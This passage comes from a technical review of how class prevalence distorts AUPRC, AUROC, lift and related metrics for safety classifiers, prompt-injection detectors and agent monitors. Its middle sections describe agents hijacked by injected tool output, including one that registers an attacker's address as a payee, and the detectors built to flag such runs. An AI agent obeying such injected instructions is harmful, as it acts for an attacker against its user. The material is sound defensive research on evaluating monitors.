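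### What papers on safety detectors now report

Recent papers differ in which metrics they publish and in whether a reader can work out the random baseline.

| Source | Metrics | Class shares given? |
|---|---|---|
| *Granite Guardian* | AUROC, AUPRC, F1, precision, recall, recall at fixed FPRs | yes |
| Liu and colleagues | F1, calibration error | yes |
| Chu and colleagues | AUPRC, F1, precision, recall, FPR | yes |
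| OpenAI (2026) | AUPRC for each category | no |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold, so it falls with precision when positives become rarer. Chu and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.68 for Llama-Guard-3-8B on a test set with 20% positives. With the same TPR and FPR, F1 would be 0.59 on their full data pool, which has 7.18% positives.

Averaging F1 over several test sets mixes their prevalences. *SafetyAnalyst* (2024) averages F1 across test sets, weighting each by its number of prompts. Two of the test sets, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, contain no negatives, so false alarms are impossible and F1 depends only on recall. A detector that flags every prompt scores 1 on both.

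*Granite Guardian* has the most complete set of metrics in the table, but its main comparison pools all the test sets. On the pool, Llama Guard gets an AUROC of 0.824 and an AUPRC of 0.803, where the random baseline for AUPRC is about 0.40. Pooling also affects AUROC. ToxicChat supplies more than a third of the pool's harmless items but less than a tenth of its harmful ones, so many of the pairs used to compute AUROC match a harmless ToxicChat item with a harmful item from another dataset. A detector that tends to give short chat messages low scores will have a higher pooled AUROC for that reason alone.

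Chu and colleagues state that 20% of their test prompts are harmful but don't list the random baseline of 0.20 beside their AUPRCs, so readers have to know to infer it from that percentage. Weng and colleagues make this easier by reporting the class shares alongside AUPRC and AUROC.

Other papers state the size of a test set more often than its class shares. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists 2,853 prompts for ToxicChat and 1,680 for OpenAI's set. These totals are still useful, because 2,853 is the size of the annotated part of ToxicChat, so the random AUPRC baseline is 0.127 rather than 0.071.

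OpenAI's 2026 document reports an AUPRC of 0.875 for violence, which OpenAI measured when it released the model in September 2024. Markov and colleagues reported 0.737 for an earlier model in 2022. The 2026 document links to the same public dataset, but that dataset has labels for eight categories and the document reports scores for thirteen, so OpenAI must have added labels or used other data. The comparison would be sound if the items and labels were identical. Without the class counts, readers can't tell whether the baseline for violence also changed.

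## Detectors of hijacked agents at controlled attack rates

An AI agent calls tools, such as a mail client or a payment service, and reads what they return. An attacker who controls some of that text can hide instructions in it, and an agent that obeys them is hijacked. In the audit by Abbasi and colleagues described in the first section, the share of attacks or anomalies ranged from 16% to 86% across test sets, but no evaluation varied that share.

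*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) used the test set with the highest share of attacks, 86.3%. Its detector had an AUPRC of 0.974 on that set, where random scores would get 0.863, and 0.758 on another set with 49.7% attacks. At the thresholds used, the detector's average TPR and FPR on the first set imply a precision of about 0.98. At an attack rate of 2%, the same TPR and FPR would give a precision of about 0.13.

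Abbasi and colleagues scored several detectors on one nearly balanced test set, then recomputed precision and AUPRC for attack rates between 1% and 10%.

### The records and the detectors

The test records come from a dataset by Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), *AgentDrift*. It has 12,536 synthetic logs of agents at work, all written by one language model, Llama 3.3 70B, in four categories:

- In benign records, the agent completes an ordinary task.
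- In attacked records, the agent obeys an injected instruction. In one, a lookup of loan fees returns a fake policy that demands verification by an outside address, and the agent registers that address as a payee.
- Hard negatives are legitimate but look suspicious. In one, an email asks for a document to go to an audit address, which belongs to the user's own company.
- In failed attacks, the agent reads an injected instruction and refuses it.

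The main test pool has 831 attacked records as positives and 825 negatives, of which 600 are benign and 225 are hard negatives. Abbasi and colleagues scored the failed attacks separately.

Four detectors were trained on other AgentDrift records. The behavioural regression uses ten features that don't include tool names, such as the number of calls and the length of the tools' outputs. The combined regression adds a count of calls to each tool. The sequence model is a small neural network that takes the tool names in order, along with the same ten features, as input. The text regression uses word frequencies in the whole log, including the injected text.

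The fifth detector, AlignmentCheck, is a prompt released by Meta. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and the model judges whether the newest action serves some other purpose. Abbasi and colleagues ran it on Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5. A record's score is the highest probability of a "true" verdict at any step for Llama, and the number of flagged steps for Claude.

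### Recomputing precision for a chosen attack rate

For each trained detector, Abbasi and colleagues set a threshold that flags 80% of the attacked records in the training data. At its threshold, the combined regression had a TPR of 0.771 and an FPR of 0.192 on the test pool. It flagged 641 attacked records and 158 negatives, so its precision was 641/799, or 0.80.

At an attack rate of 2% there are 49 negatives for each positive, but the pool has only 825/831, or 0.99. Each negative in the pool therefore has to count as 49/0.99, or about 49.4 negatives. The 158 false alarms become about 7,800, and precision becomes

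641 / (641 + 7,800) = 0.076.

That is about twelve false alarms for every true one, from the same scores and the same threshold.

Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, give the general formula. Let π₀ be the reference prevalence, and TP and FP the numbers of positives and negatives flagged. Then

calibrated precision = TP / (TP + w·FP), where w = (π / (1−π)) × ((1−π₀) / π₀).

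The weight w replaces the test set's class ratio with the chosen one. Computing this precision at each positive's score and averaging the results gives calibrated average precision, which is the AUPRC that Abbasi and colleagues report at each attack rate.

In the first section's example of ten prompts, the positives are at ranks 1, 3 and 6. For a reference prevalence of 2%, the weight w on each negative is 3/7 × 49 = 21. The precisions at the three positives are 1, 2/(2 + 21) and 3/(3 + 63), or 1, 0.09 and 0.05, and their mean is 0.38. Replacing each negative with 21 copies would give the same answer.

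Siblini and colleagues tested the formula on artificial data while lowering the prevalence from 0.5 to 0.001. Ordinary AUPRC fell steeply, while calibrated AUPRC stayed almost constant. Calibrated AUPRC still fell, as it should, when they made the two classes harder to tell apart.

Siblini and colleagues suggest setting π₀ to the average prevalence across groups when comparing groups within a dataset, and to the lowest prevalence expected in deployment when planning one. They warn that the choice can change which detector comes out best, because a lower π₀ gives false alarms more weight.

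The same correction changes the interpretation of some audited results. *Skynet* (2026) describes a detector trained only on benign records and tested on several collections of anomalies, each against the same 562 benign records. It flagged five of the benign records, an FPR of 0.89%. The last column of the table shows the results of applying the formula to the published rates.

| Anomalies from | Number | Share of test set | TPR | Reported precision | Precision at 2% |
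|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 111 | 16.5% | 1.000 | 0.957 | 0.70 |
| AgentErrorBench | 200 | 26.2% | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.70 |
| ATBench | 497 | 46.9% | 0.827 | 0.988 | 0.65 |
| All three | 808 | 59.0% | 0.894 | 0.993 | 0.67 |

Reported precision is lowest on the first collection, where the detector caught every anomaly, and higher on ATBench, where it missed 17% of them. When precision is recomputed at the same attack rate, the order is reversed. The recomputed values are rough because, with only five false alarms, the true FPR could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2%. A recomputed precision of 0.70 could therefore be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9.

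### Why discarding positives is worse

An alternative is to discard positives until the test set has the desired attack rate. With 825 negatives, a 2% rate allows only 17 of the 831 attacked records, so the result depends heavily on which 17 are kept. An earlier version of the study by Abbasi and colleagues used this method, and its confidence interval for the combined regression's AUPRC at 2% was 2.46 times as wide as in the later version. Narrowing an interval that much by collecting more data would normally take about six times as many records.

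Discarding positives also raises the random baseline. With 17 positives among 842 items, random scores have an expected average precision of about 0.028, by the formula for small test sets. With reweighting, the random detectors averaged 0.022.

Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, show that discarding negatives is a problem too. They used an image classifier to find pictures of one kind of lizard, which made up 0.1% of a large test set, and wanted its precision-recall curve at 1% prevalence. Thirty random subsets of 5,000 images gave visibly different curves. They advise keeping every item and adjusting the precision by formula. Averaging over many subsets also works, but slowly. On credit card transactions, Siblini and colleagues found that the mean of 1,000 random subsets came very close to the formula's value.

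Reweighting adds no information about the negatives. At an attack rate of 0.1%, each negative in the AgentDrift pool would count as about 1,000 negatives. A single negative ranked above every attacked record would then keep precision below 0.5 at every threshold. Abbasi and colleagues chose 1% as their lowest rate for AUPRC because of the size of the pool.

### Results at 1%, 2% and 10%

The first table gives AUPRC and AUROC, with 95% intervals in brackets. The intervals come from 2,000 bootstrap resamples of the full pool, except in the last row, where they show the spread of 2,000 random detectors.

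| Detector | AUROC | AUPRC at 1% | AUPRC at 2% | AUPRC at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text regression | 0.999 (0.999–1.000) | 0.975 (0.960–0.991) | 0.984 (0.973–0.994) | 0.996 (0.992–0.998) |
| Sequence model | 0.936 (0.922–0.947) | 0.265 (0.177–0.442) | 0.382 (0.282–0.537) | 0.699 (0.628–0.770) |
| Combined regression | 0.879 (0.862–0.895) | 0.156 (0.121–0.261) | 0.232 (0.183–0.330) | 0.523 (0.466–0.590) |
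| AlignmentCheck, Llama | 0.856 (0.837–0.874) | 0.048 (0.040–0.067) | 0.089 (0.075–0.117) | 0.338 (0.298–0.395) |
| Behavioural regression | 0.830 (0.810–0.849) | 0.098 (0.076–0.175) | 0.152 (0.119–0.231) | 0.403 (0.354–0.462) |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude | 0.817 (0.796–0.837) | 0.038 (0.032–0.060) | 0.072 (0.062–0.100) | 0.287 (0.256–0.333) |
| Random scores | 0.500 | 0.011 (0.009–0.016) | 0.022 (0.019–0.027) | 0.102 (0.093–0.114) |

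The second table gives the operating points. The Claude version of AlignmentCheck has no trained threshold, so its row uses the released rule, which flags a record if any step looks misaligned.

| Detector | TPR | FPR | Precision at 2% | Alerts per 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text regression | 0.763 | 0.000 | 1.000 (at least 0.771) | 15 |
| Sequence model | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 (0.184–0.328) | 58 |
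| Combined regression | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 (0.067–0.088) | 203 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama | 0.769 | 0.173 | 0.083 (0.072–0.096) | 185 |
| Behavioural regression | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 (0.048–0.061) | 294 |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.054 (0.049–0.060) | 324 |

At a 2% attack rate, 92% of the combined regression's alerts are false, even though its AUROC of 0.879 would be respectable in most papers and its AUPRC of 0.232 is more than ten times the random baseline. Someone auditing 1,000 sessions would open 203 to find about 15 of the 20 hijacks.

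The sequence model's AUROC is only 0.057 higher than the combined regression's, but its precision is three times as high. Part of the gain in precision comes from a stricter threshold, since the sequence model caught 68% of the attacks and the combined regression caught 77%. The sequence model's AUPRC, which doesn't depend on one threshold, is still clearly higher.

The text regression's near-perfect scores are poor evidence that it can detect hijacks. Pinjari and Saint-Germain generated each category with its own instructions, which affected the wording. Abbasi and colleagues found that the token "2026" occurs in 74% of the benign training records and 5% of the attacked ones. A detector that counts words can exploit many such differences.

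The AUPRC intervals widen relative to the estimates as attacks become rarer, and at a 1% attack rate most of them extend much further above the estimate than below it. The combined regression's estimate at that rate, for example, is 0.156, with an interval from 0.121 to 0.261. A likely reason for the asymmetry is that a few negatives near the top of the ranking, each counted about 100 times, lower the estimate. A bootstrap resample that misses some of them gives a much higher value.

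### A higher AUROC with a lower AUPRC

The Llama version of AlignmentCheck has a higher AUROC than the behavioural regression (0.856 against 0.830) and higher precision at the threshold (0.083 against 0.054), but a much lower AUPRC at 2% (0.089 against 0.152). The intervals overlap slightly for AUROC but not for precision or AUPRC at 2%, so chance is unlikely to explain why the metrics rank the two detectors differently.

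The ROC curves of AlignmentCheck and the behavioural regression must cross. Brabec and colleagues note that if one detector's ROC curve is never below another's, its precision-recall curve is never below the other's either, whatever the prevalence. AlignmentCheck has the lower FPR near its threshold, where it catches 77% of the attacks. If it had the lower FPR at every level of recall, it would also have the higher AUPRC, which it does not. The behavioural regression must therefore have the lower FPR at some other level of recall.

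The behavioural regression has higher precision at the top of its ranking, and AlignmentCheck has fewer false alarms further down. The regression's published precision is 0.054 at a recall of 0.795, and it can't exceed 0.067 at higher recalls because the FPR there is at least 0.284. For its mean precision over all recalls to reach 0.152, its precision must therefore average at least 0.17 over the first 79.5% of the positives. The same reasoning gives AlignmentCheck an average of at most 0.11 over its first 76.9%.

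These two advantages affect AUROC and AUPRC differently. Suppose the attack rate is 2% and a detector's FPR at a recall of 0.2 drops from 0.02 to 0.01. Precision at that recall rises from 0.17 to 0.29. If the FPR at a recall of 0.78 instead drops from 0.284 to 0.173, about the gap between the two detectors at their thresholds, precision rises from 0.05 to 0.08. The second improvement adds eleven times as much to AUROC as the first, because AUROC depends on the average FPR across recall levels. The first adds about four times as much to AUPRC as the second, because AUPRC averages precision instead.

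AlignmentCheck's precision hardly changes along its ranking. Its mean precision of 0.089 is close to the 0.083 at the threshold. Perhaps the language model gives many verdicts a probability near 1 whether they are right or wrong, which would mix false alarms with true ones at the top of the ranking. The Claude version has an even coarser score, because AgentDrift records have at most 11 steps.

The disagreement shrinks as attacks become more common. The behavioural regression's AUPRC is twice that of AlignmentCheck at a 1% attack rate, 1.7 times at 2% and 1.2 times at 10%, where the intervals overlap. The order might switch at a high enough attack rate, as it does for two detectors that Brabec and colleagues plot across a range of prevalences. A team that can review only the few most suspicious sessions would do better with the behavioural regression. To catch about four fifths of the hijacks,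 however, it would have to read 185 alerts per 1,000 sessions with AlignmentCheck and 294 with the regression.

### Which negatives the precision refers to

Reweighting assumes that the items within each class stay the same in kind. If hard negatives are more common in real traffic than in the test set, the FPR will be higher there and the recomputed precision will be wrong. The FPR on any mixture is the average of the FPRs on its parts, weighted by their shares. The combined regression flagged 11.8% of benign records and 38.7% of hard negatives. With 27% hard negatives in the pool, this gives

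0.73 × 0.118 + 0.27 × 0.387 = 0.19.

The next table shows its precision at a 2% attack rate for different negatives. The value for failed attacks has no interval because it comes from applying the formula to their published FPR.

| Negatives | FPR | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Benign records only | 0.118 | 0.117 (0.097–0.145) |
| The pool's mixture | 0.192 | 0.076 (0.067–0.088) |
| Failed attacks only | 0.218 | 0.067 |
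| Hard negatives only | 0.387 | 0.039 (0.034–0.047) |

Switching from benign records to hard negatives cuts precision to a third. With benign records alone, the attack rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.6% to lower precision as much. Precision at a 2% attack rate therefore means little without a description of the other 98% of records.

Whether a negative is hard also depends on the detector. Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested a simple regression on the same records, and it flagged 11.6% of the hard negatives, barely more than the 10.5% of benign records. Its most important feature was whether the agent had sent something to an address outside the user's organisation, which hard negatives rarely involve. It flagged 18.7% of the failed attacks. Pinjari and Saint-Germain, like Abbasi and colleagues, recommend reporting the FPR separately for each kind of negative.

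Differences can be much larger between kinds of text. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen detectors of injected instructions on harmless material. One of them, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web pages, 1.2% of emails, 30.1% of the tool outputs in AgentDojo (a set of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks for agents) and 66.9% of those in τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Even if it caught every attack, its precision at a 2% attack rate would be 0.80 on the web pages, 0.06 on AgentDojo and 0.03 on τ-bench.

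### AUROC depends on the negatives too

Hard negatives lower AUROC, as the first section noted. The negative in a randomly chosen pair comes from each kind in proportion to its share, so

AUROC = sum over kinds of (share of negatives × AUROC against that kind).

A test set full of easy negatives gives a high AUROC, however badly the detector does on the rest.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested probes on six language models running AgentDojo tasks. Probes are simple linear classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The positives were moments just after the agent had read injected text. In the usual evaluation, where the negatives are other moments from the same attacked runs, the median AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.87 when the negatives were "clean twins" of the attacks, meaning the same moment of the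 same task without the injection.

The usual negatives are easy to tell from attacks because they come at different points in the conversation and often follow shorter tool outputs. A regression on seven such features, without the model's activations, scored 0.96 to 0.98 in the usual evaluation but only 0.65 to 0.75 against the clean twins. When Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins, harmless text formatted like an attack, and plainly worded attacks to the training data, the probes' median AUROC against the twins rose to 0.98. The usual evaluation couldn't have shown this improvement because both the old and the new probes scored nearly 1.00 on it.

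*The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* reports a similar case for an agent that reads screens. A probe distinguished screens with a malicious banner from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. The AUROC could be just as high when the banner held only scrambled, meaningless text, and the probe didn't reliably separate malicious banners from scrambled ones.

### From AgentDrift to AgentDojo

Abbasi and colleagues also tested their AgentDrift detectors on two pools of recorded AgentDojo runs from five commercial models. The first pool had 2,294 compromised runs, in which the attacker achieved their goal, and 392 benign runs without an attack. The second added 4,987 runs with unsuccessful attacks as negatives. The table also includes a fifth trained detector, a small neural network that reads a numerical summary of each step's text.

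| Detector | AUROC, benign negatives only | AUROC, unsuccessful attacks added |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural regression | 0.482 (0.436–0.521) | 0.626 (0.575–0.669) |
| Combined regression | 0.473 (0.427–0.512) | 0.626 (0.574–0.670) |
| Sequence model | 0.513 (0.464–0.551) | 0.645 (0.593–0.689) |
| Step-text model | 0.481 (0.399–0.560) | 0.572 (0.490–0.657) |
| Text regression | 0.520 (0.473–0.565) | 0.626 (0.578–0.666) |
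| AlignmentCheck, Llama | 0.930 (0.909–0.951) | 0.916 (0.897–0.932) |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude | 0.934 (0.915–0.952) | 0.918 (0.899–0.936) |

On the first pool, no detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance. The same five designs scored between 0.741 and 0.996 when Abbasi and colleagues trained them on other AgentDojo tasks, so the task is learnable. AlignmentCheck, which they did not train on either dataset, ranked the runs well. That result may somewhat overstate its performance, since Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo.

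On the second pool, the same trained detectors have AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.65. Unsuccessful attacks make up 93% of the negatives there, and these detectors tend to give them lower scores than benign runs. For the combined regression, the averaging formula implies an AUROC of about 0.64 against unsuccessful attacks, while its AUROC against benign runs is still 0.473. Someone who saw only the second column might conclude that this detector had kept some of its skill, even though it still couldn't tell hijacked sessions from benign ones.

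Adding the same negatives can also lower AUROC. Five fixed phrases from AgentDojo's attacks appear in 99.6% of the compromised runs and in none of the benign ones, so a rule that searches for them has an AUROC of 0.998 on the first pool. The phrases also appear in 94.7% of the unsuccessful attacks, so the rule can barely distinguish attacks the agent obeyed from those it didn't, and its AUROC on the second pool works out at 0.56.

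Raw AUPRC would be misleading on both pools. Compromised runs make up 85% of the first pool and 30% of the second, so random scores would get AUPRCs of about 0.85 and 0.30. By the lower limit derived earlier, the combined regression's AUPRC on the first pool must be at least 0.75, even though its AUROC is 0.473. On the second pool, an AUROC of 0.626 limits AUPRC to at most about 0.72. AUPRC would therefore fall from the first pool to the second even though AUROC rises.

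A good AUROC on AgentDojo doesn't guarantee useful alerts either. The two versions of AlignmentCheck have almost the same AUROC on the first pool. With the released rule, the Llama version flags 90.0% of the compromised runs and 17.3% of the benign ones, for a precision of 0.096 (0.071–0.141) at a 2% attack rate. The Claude version flags 88.3% and 3.8%, for a precision of 0.320 (0.203–0.591) at the same attack rate. The second interval is wide because the Claude version raised only 15 false alarms in 392 benign runs.

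## Adjusting AUPRC for comparison between test sets

In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) built detectors for wrong tool calls by 18 language models. A positive was a wrong call, so a more reliable model produced fewer positives. The models they kept for the main analysis had error rates between 9% and 16%. To compare AUPRCs across models, they divided each one by the model's error rate, which gives the lift.

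Each model attempted 750 tasks from a public benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. An automatic checker marked each call as correct or as one of six kinds of error, such as a wrong value or an invented tool. The detectors were linear probes on the model's activations at the last token of the call. Yeats and colleagues trained a separate probe at every fifth layer on 70% of the calls and tested it on the other 30%. Each test set had about 225 calls, including 20 to 37 errors.

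Most models had an AUROC above 0.80 and a lift above 3.5 at most layers. Probes on the models with 70 billion parameters scored about 0.06 higher in AUROC and about 2 higher in lift than probes on the models with about 8 billion. Yeats and colleagues also report AUROC because it doesn't depend on the proportion of examples in each class, which makes it reliable for comparing models with different error rates.

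That was a sensible precaution, because lift depends on error rates. By the paper's counts, the smaller models got 14.6% of calls wrong on average and the larger ones 11.3%. Among the smaller models, probes did better on those with general training than on those trained specifically to use tools, by about 0.05 in AUROC and 0.5 in lift. These two groups had almost the same average error rate. Between the smaller and larger models, whose error rates differed, a similar gain in AUROC came with four times the gain in lift. The shapes of the ROC curves may explain some of this difference, but lower prevalence probably explains some of it too.

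The larger models' advantage is still real. At the threshold that catches 90% of errors, their probes had an average FPR of about 34% in the later layers, compared with 50–60% for the smaller models. (Each probe judged its own model's calls, so a larger model's errors may also have been easier or harder to spot.)

### Lift and chance-corrected AUPRC

Lift is 1 for a random detector and 1/π for a perfect one. The other common correction subtracts the random baseline and divides by the room left above it:

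chance-corrected AUPRC = (AUPRC − π) / (1 − π).

This score is 0 for a random detector and 1 for a perfect one at any prevalence. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) calls the score "prevalence-corrected AUPRC" and averages it over five types of error. *Who Sent It or How It Moved?* (2026), a study of money-laundering detectors, calls it "normalized lift" and describes it as "comparable across prevalences".

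We can test that description with the fixed ROC curve from the section on Llama Guard, which has an AUROC of 0.90. Only the prevalence changes between the rows, so a score that removed its effect would be the same in every row.

| Prevalence | AUPRC | Lift | Highest possible lift | Chance-corrected AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48.4% | 0.921 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.85 |
| 31.1% | 0.875 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 0.82 |
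| 7.1% | 0.734 | 10.3 | 14 | 0.71 |
| 2.0% | 0.628 | 31.4 | 50 | 0.62 |

As positives become rarer, lift rises more than sixteenfold, while chance-corrected AUPRC falls by about a quarter. A reader comparing the first and last rows would conclude that the detector had improved if they used lift, but that it had got worse if they used chance-corrected AUPRC.

*Who Sent It or How It Moved?* uses two benchmarks with prevalences of 2.3% and 9.8%. The fixed curve would have a chance-corrected AUPRC of 0.63 at the first prevalence and 0.74 at the second, so a gap of 0.11 between the benchmarks could arise even if a detector separates the classes equally well on both.

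The formula for AUPRC minus its baseline, from the section on detectors that score below prevalence, shows why both corrections fail:

lift − 1 = (1−π) × mean of ((TPR − FPR) / share flagged)

chance-corrected AUPRC = π × mean of ((TPR − FPR) / share flagged)

π drops out of the formula for a random detector because TPR − FPR is 0 at every threshold, but it remains for any better detector, both in front of the mean and in the share flagged, which is π·TPR + (1−π)·FPR.

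A weaker detector can lose much more as prevalence falls. *Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers* (Pinker, 2018) simulated patients' risk scores from two overlapping bell curves and changed only the share of patients who were positive. AUROC stayed near 0.76, but AUPRC fell from 0.753 at a prevalence of 50% to 0.118 at 2.5%. Lift therefore rises from 1.5 to 4.7, while chance-corrected AUPRC falls from 0.51 to 0.10.

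The ceiling on lift matters most when a paper ranks tasks by lift. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer*, predicted complications from patients' blood tests. Of their eight groups of outcomes, a rare group of bone marrow disorders had the highest lift, 6.1, with an AUROC of 0.71. Kidney disease had a higher AUROC, 0.74, but a lift of only 2.5. Cardiovascular disease had a prevalence of 30%, so even perfect predictions would have had a lift of only 3.3. Lübberstedt and colleagues point out that lift was highest for the rarest outcomes. The estimate of 6.1 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 15.1.

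Dividing lift by its ceiling doesn't help, because (AUPRC/π) / (1/π) is just AUPRC.

Boyd and colleagues proposed a different correction, which subtracts the lowest possible AUPRC instead of the random one, so that the worst ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1. They object to subtracting the random baseline because scores can then be negative and their range varies with prevalence. But under their correction, a random detector's score varies with prevalence, from 0.28 at 50% to 0.01 at 2%. The fixed curve's score falls from 0.89 to 0.62 over the four prevalences in the table. They report a "disconcerting" difference in their own test, where a model trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives had a corrected score of 0.785 on a balanced test set and 0.316 on the original one, which had 24 negatives for each positive.

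On a single test set, all three corrections keep the detectors in the same order as AUPRC, since each is an increasing function of AUPRC when π is fixed. They can still make a results table easier to read.

### Precision-recall-gain curves

Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, rescale precision and recall before computing an area. They start from F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A detector that flags everything has a precision equal to the prevalence, π, and a recall of 1. Any detector with precision or recall below π has a lower F1, so they set the bottom of both scales at π.

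They also replace the ordinary scale with a harmonic one, which is linear in 1/precision and 1/recall. The reason is that 1/precision equals 1 + FP/TP, where TP and FP are the numbers of positives and negatives flagged. It therefore grows in step with the number of false alarms per true alarm, whereas precision itself doesn't. With FN for the number of positives missed, the two new quantities are

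precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1−π) × precision) = 1 − (π/(1−π)) × FP/TP

recall gain = (recall − π) / ((1−π) × recall) = 1 − (π/(1−π)) × FN/TP.

In the first section's example of three harmful and seven harmless prompts, a threshold of 0.80 flags two positives and one negative and misses one positive. Precision gain and recall gain are both 1 − (3/7) × (1/2), or 0.79. Replacing each negative with ten copies raises the false alarms from 1 to 10 and the negatives from 7 to 70. Precision gain is then 1 − (3/70) × (10/2), still 0.79, but recall gain rises to 1 − (3/70) × (1/2), or 0.98.

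Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, proves that precision gain doesn't depend on prevalence (π), because it equals 1 − FPR/TPR. Recall gain does depend on π, so a change in prevalence stretches or compresses the precision-recall-gain curve horizontally.

The area under the curve of precision gain against recall gain is 0 for a random detector and 1 for a perfect one. Flach and Kull prove that it determines an average of F1 over thresholds, with F1 put on the same harmonic scale and the thresholds weighted in a particular way. If the curve starts at a precision gain of 1, that average is half the area plus a quarter. This gives the area a meaning for someone who cares about F1, but it doesn't make it independent of prevalence. For the fixed ROC curve, where FPR = r⁹ at recall r, precision gain is 1 − r⁸ and the area works out as

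1 − π(1 − π⁷) / (7(1−π)).

That is 0.87 at a prevalence of 48.4%, 0.94 at 31.1%, 0.99 at 7.1% and 0.997 at 2%. The area rises as positives become rarer, whereas AUPRC falls. Siblini and colleagues warn that the area becomes "hardly usable" at extreme imbalance because nearly all the gains are close to 1.

Recall gain also changes how much each threshold contributes to the area. At a prevalence of 2%, recalls between 2% and 10% take up 82% of the horizontal axis, so the area mostly describes the very top of the ranking. At a prevalence of 48.4%, the curve leaves out every threshold that catches fewer than 48.4% of the positives, although a detector that must raise few false alarms might use one of those thresholds.

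Unlike lift, the gain area can rank detectors on one test set in a different order than AUPRC does. Flach and Kull compared 30 models on each of 886 classification tasks, and in 24% of tasks the model with the highest AUPRC was not the one with the highest gain area. On one dataset, logistic regression had a higher AUPRC than AdaBoost (0.773 to 0.724) but a lower gain area (0.687 to 0.714). AdaBoost had done badly at the top of its ranking, at recalls below π, which the gain area excludes.

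Detectors that score below the random baseline can also have extremely negative gain areas. Flach and Kull plot only positive gains, but some programs include negative gains, which have no lower limit. Detector A, the invented detector with negatives at both ends of its ranking, has an AUPRC only 10% below the baseline. Its gain area is −0.70 with negative gains included and 0.01 with them set to zero. *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict where species live, used the gain area because some species are much rarer than others. For one model, the median over species was 0.87, but the worst species scored −71.6. *SAGE* therefore reports medians, which handle the extreme values but don't remove the dependence on prevalence.

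In small samples, the area under the precision-recall-gain curve may be undefined. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a paper on software for comparing groups of patients, note that the curve needs a point where recall equals the prevalence, π. If the highest-scoring item is a positive and no other item shares its score, the first point has a recall of 1 divided by the number of positives. With 5 positives among 100 items, that recall is 0.20, which is above π = 0.05. Sutariya and Petersen offer a partial area that starts at a higher recall gain.

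### Setting the baseline when building the test set

A benchmark's designers can avoid part of the problem by giving every test set the same prevalence. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) does this for detectors that monitor an AI system trained by trial and error to land a simulated spacecraft. The detectors score every time step, and a higher score should mean that something has gone wrong, such as a noisy sensor or a stuck engine. Each flight lasts up to 500 steps, and the fault starts after step 166.

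The obvious test compares the steps after the fault with those before it. About two thirds of the steps are then positives, so the random baseline for AUPRC is 0.668. A worse problem is that the end of a flight differs from the beginning even when nothing is wrong. Mittag and colleagues measured this with a null test, labelling the later steps of fault-free flights as if a fault had occurred. On this test, a detector that responds only to faults should have an AUROC near 0.5.

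Six of the eight detectors had a null AUROC well above 0.5. The highest was 0.812 (95% interval 0.761 to 0.865), for a detector that measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart. The other five were between 0.64 and 0.68. The remaining two detectors were below 0.5, at 0.457 and 0.376, because their scores tended to fall during a normal flight.

For their main results, Mittag and colleagues therefore paired each score after the fault with the score at the same time step of a fault-free flight started from the same random seed. This makes the classes equal in size, so the baseline is about 0.5 for both AUROC and AUPRC. It also removes the advantage of scores that simply rise with time. The detector with the null AUROC of 0.812 averaged 0.901 on the original comparison but only 0.539 on the paired one. The best detector, which predicts the spacecraft's next state, fell only from 0.935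 to 0.874. Pairing corrected a problem in the choice of negatives that no adjustment for prevalence could have fixed, much as the "clean twins" did for detectors of injected instructions.

The result for CUSUM, a detector that adds up deviations from normal over time, still looks odd. Its mean AUROC of 0.495 was no better than random, but its mean AUPRC of 0.556 was above the baseline.

Averaging across flights can put a detector's mean AUPRC above the random baseline even when its mean AUROC is 0.5. Mittag and colleagues computed both metrics for each flight, then averaged them over 20 flights for each of nine kinds of fault. If the classes are balanced and a detector ranks one flight perfectly and another in exactly the reverse order, its AUROCs are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. Its AUPRCs are 1 and 0.307, the lowest possible value, with a mean of 0.65. CUSUM's performance varied a great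 deal between faults. At the threshold that caught 95% of the faulty steps, its FPR was 0.127 for the easiest kind of fault and 0.992 for the hardest, compared with about 0.95 for random scores. Its AUPRC of 0.556 is therefore weak evidence that it generally detects faults better than chance.

A shared prevalence of 50% makes AUPRCs easier to compare across faults, but these AUPRCs don't show how many alarms would be false in use, where faults are presumably much rarer. Pairing also requires a fault-free copy of each flight, which is usually available only in simulation.

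### What a reader can recover from a published AUPRC

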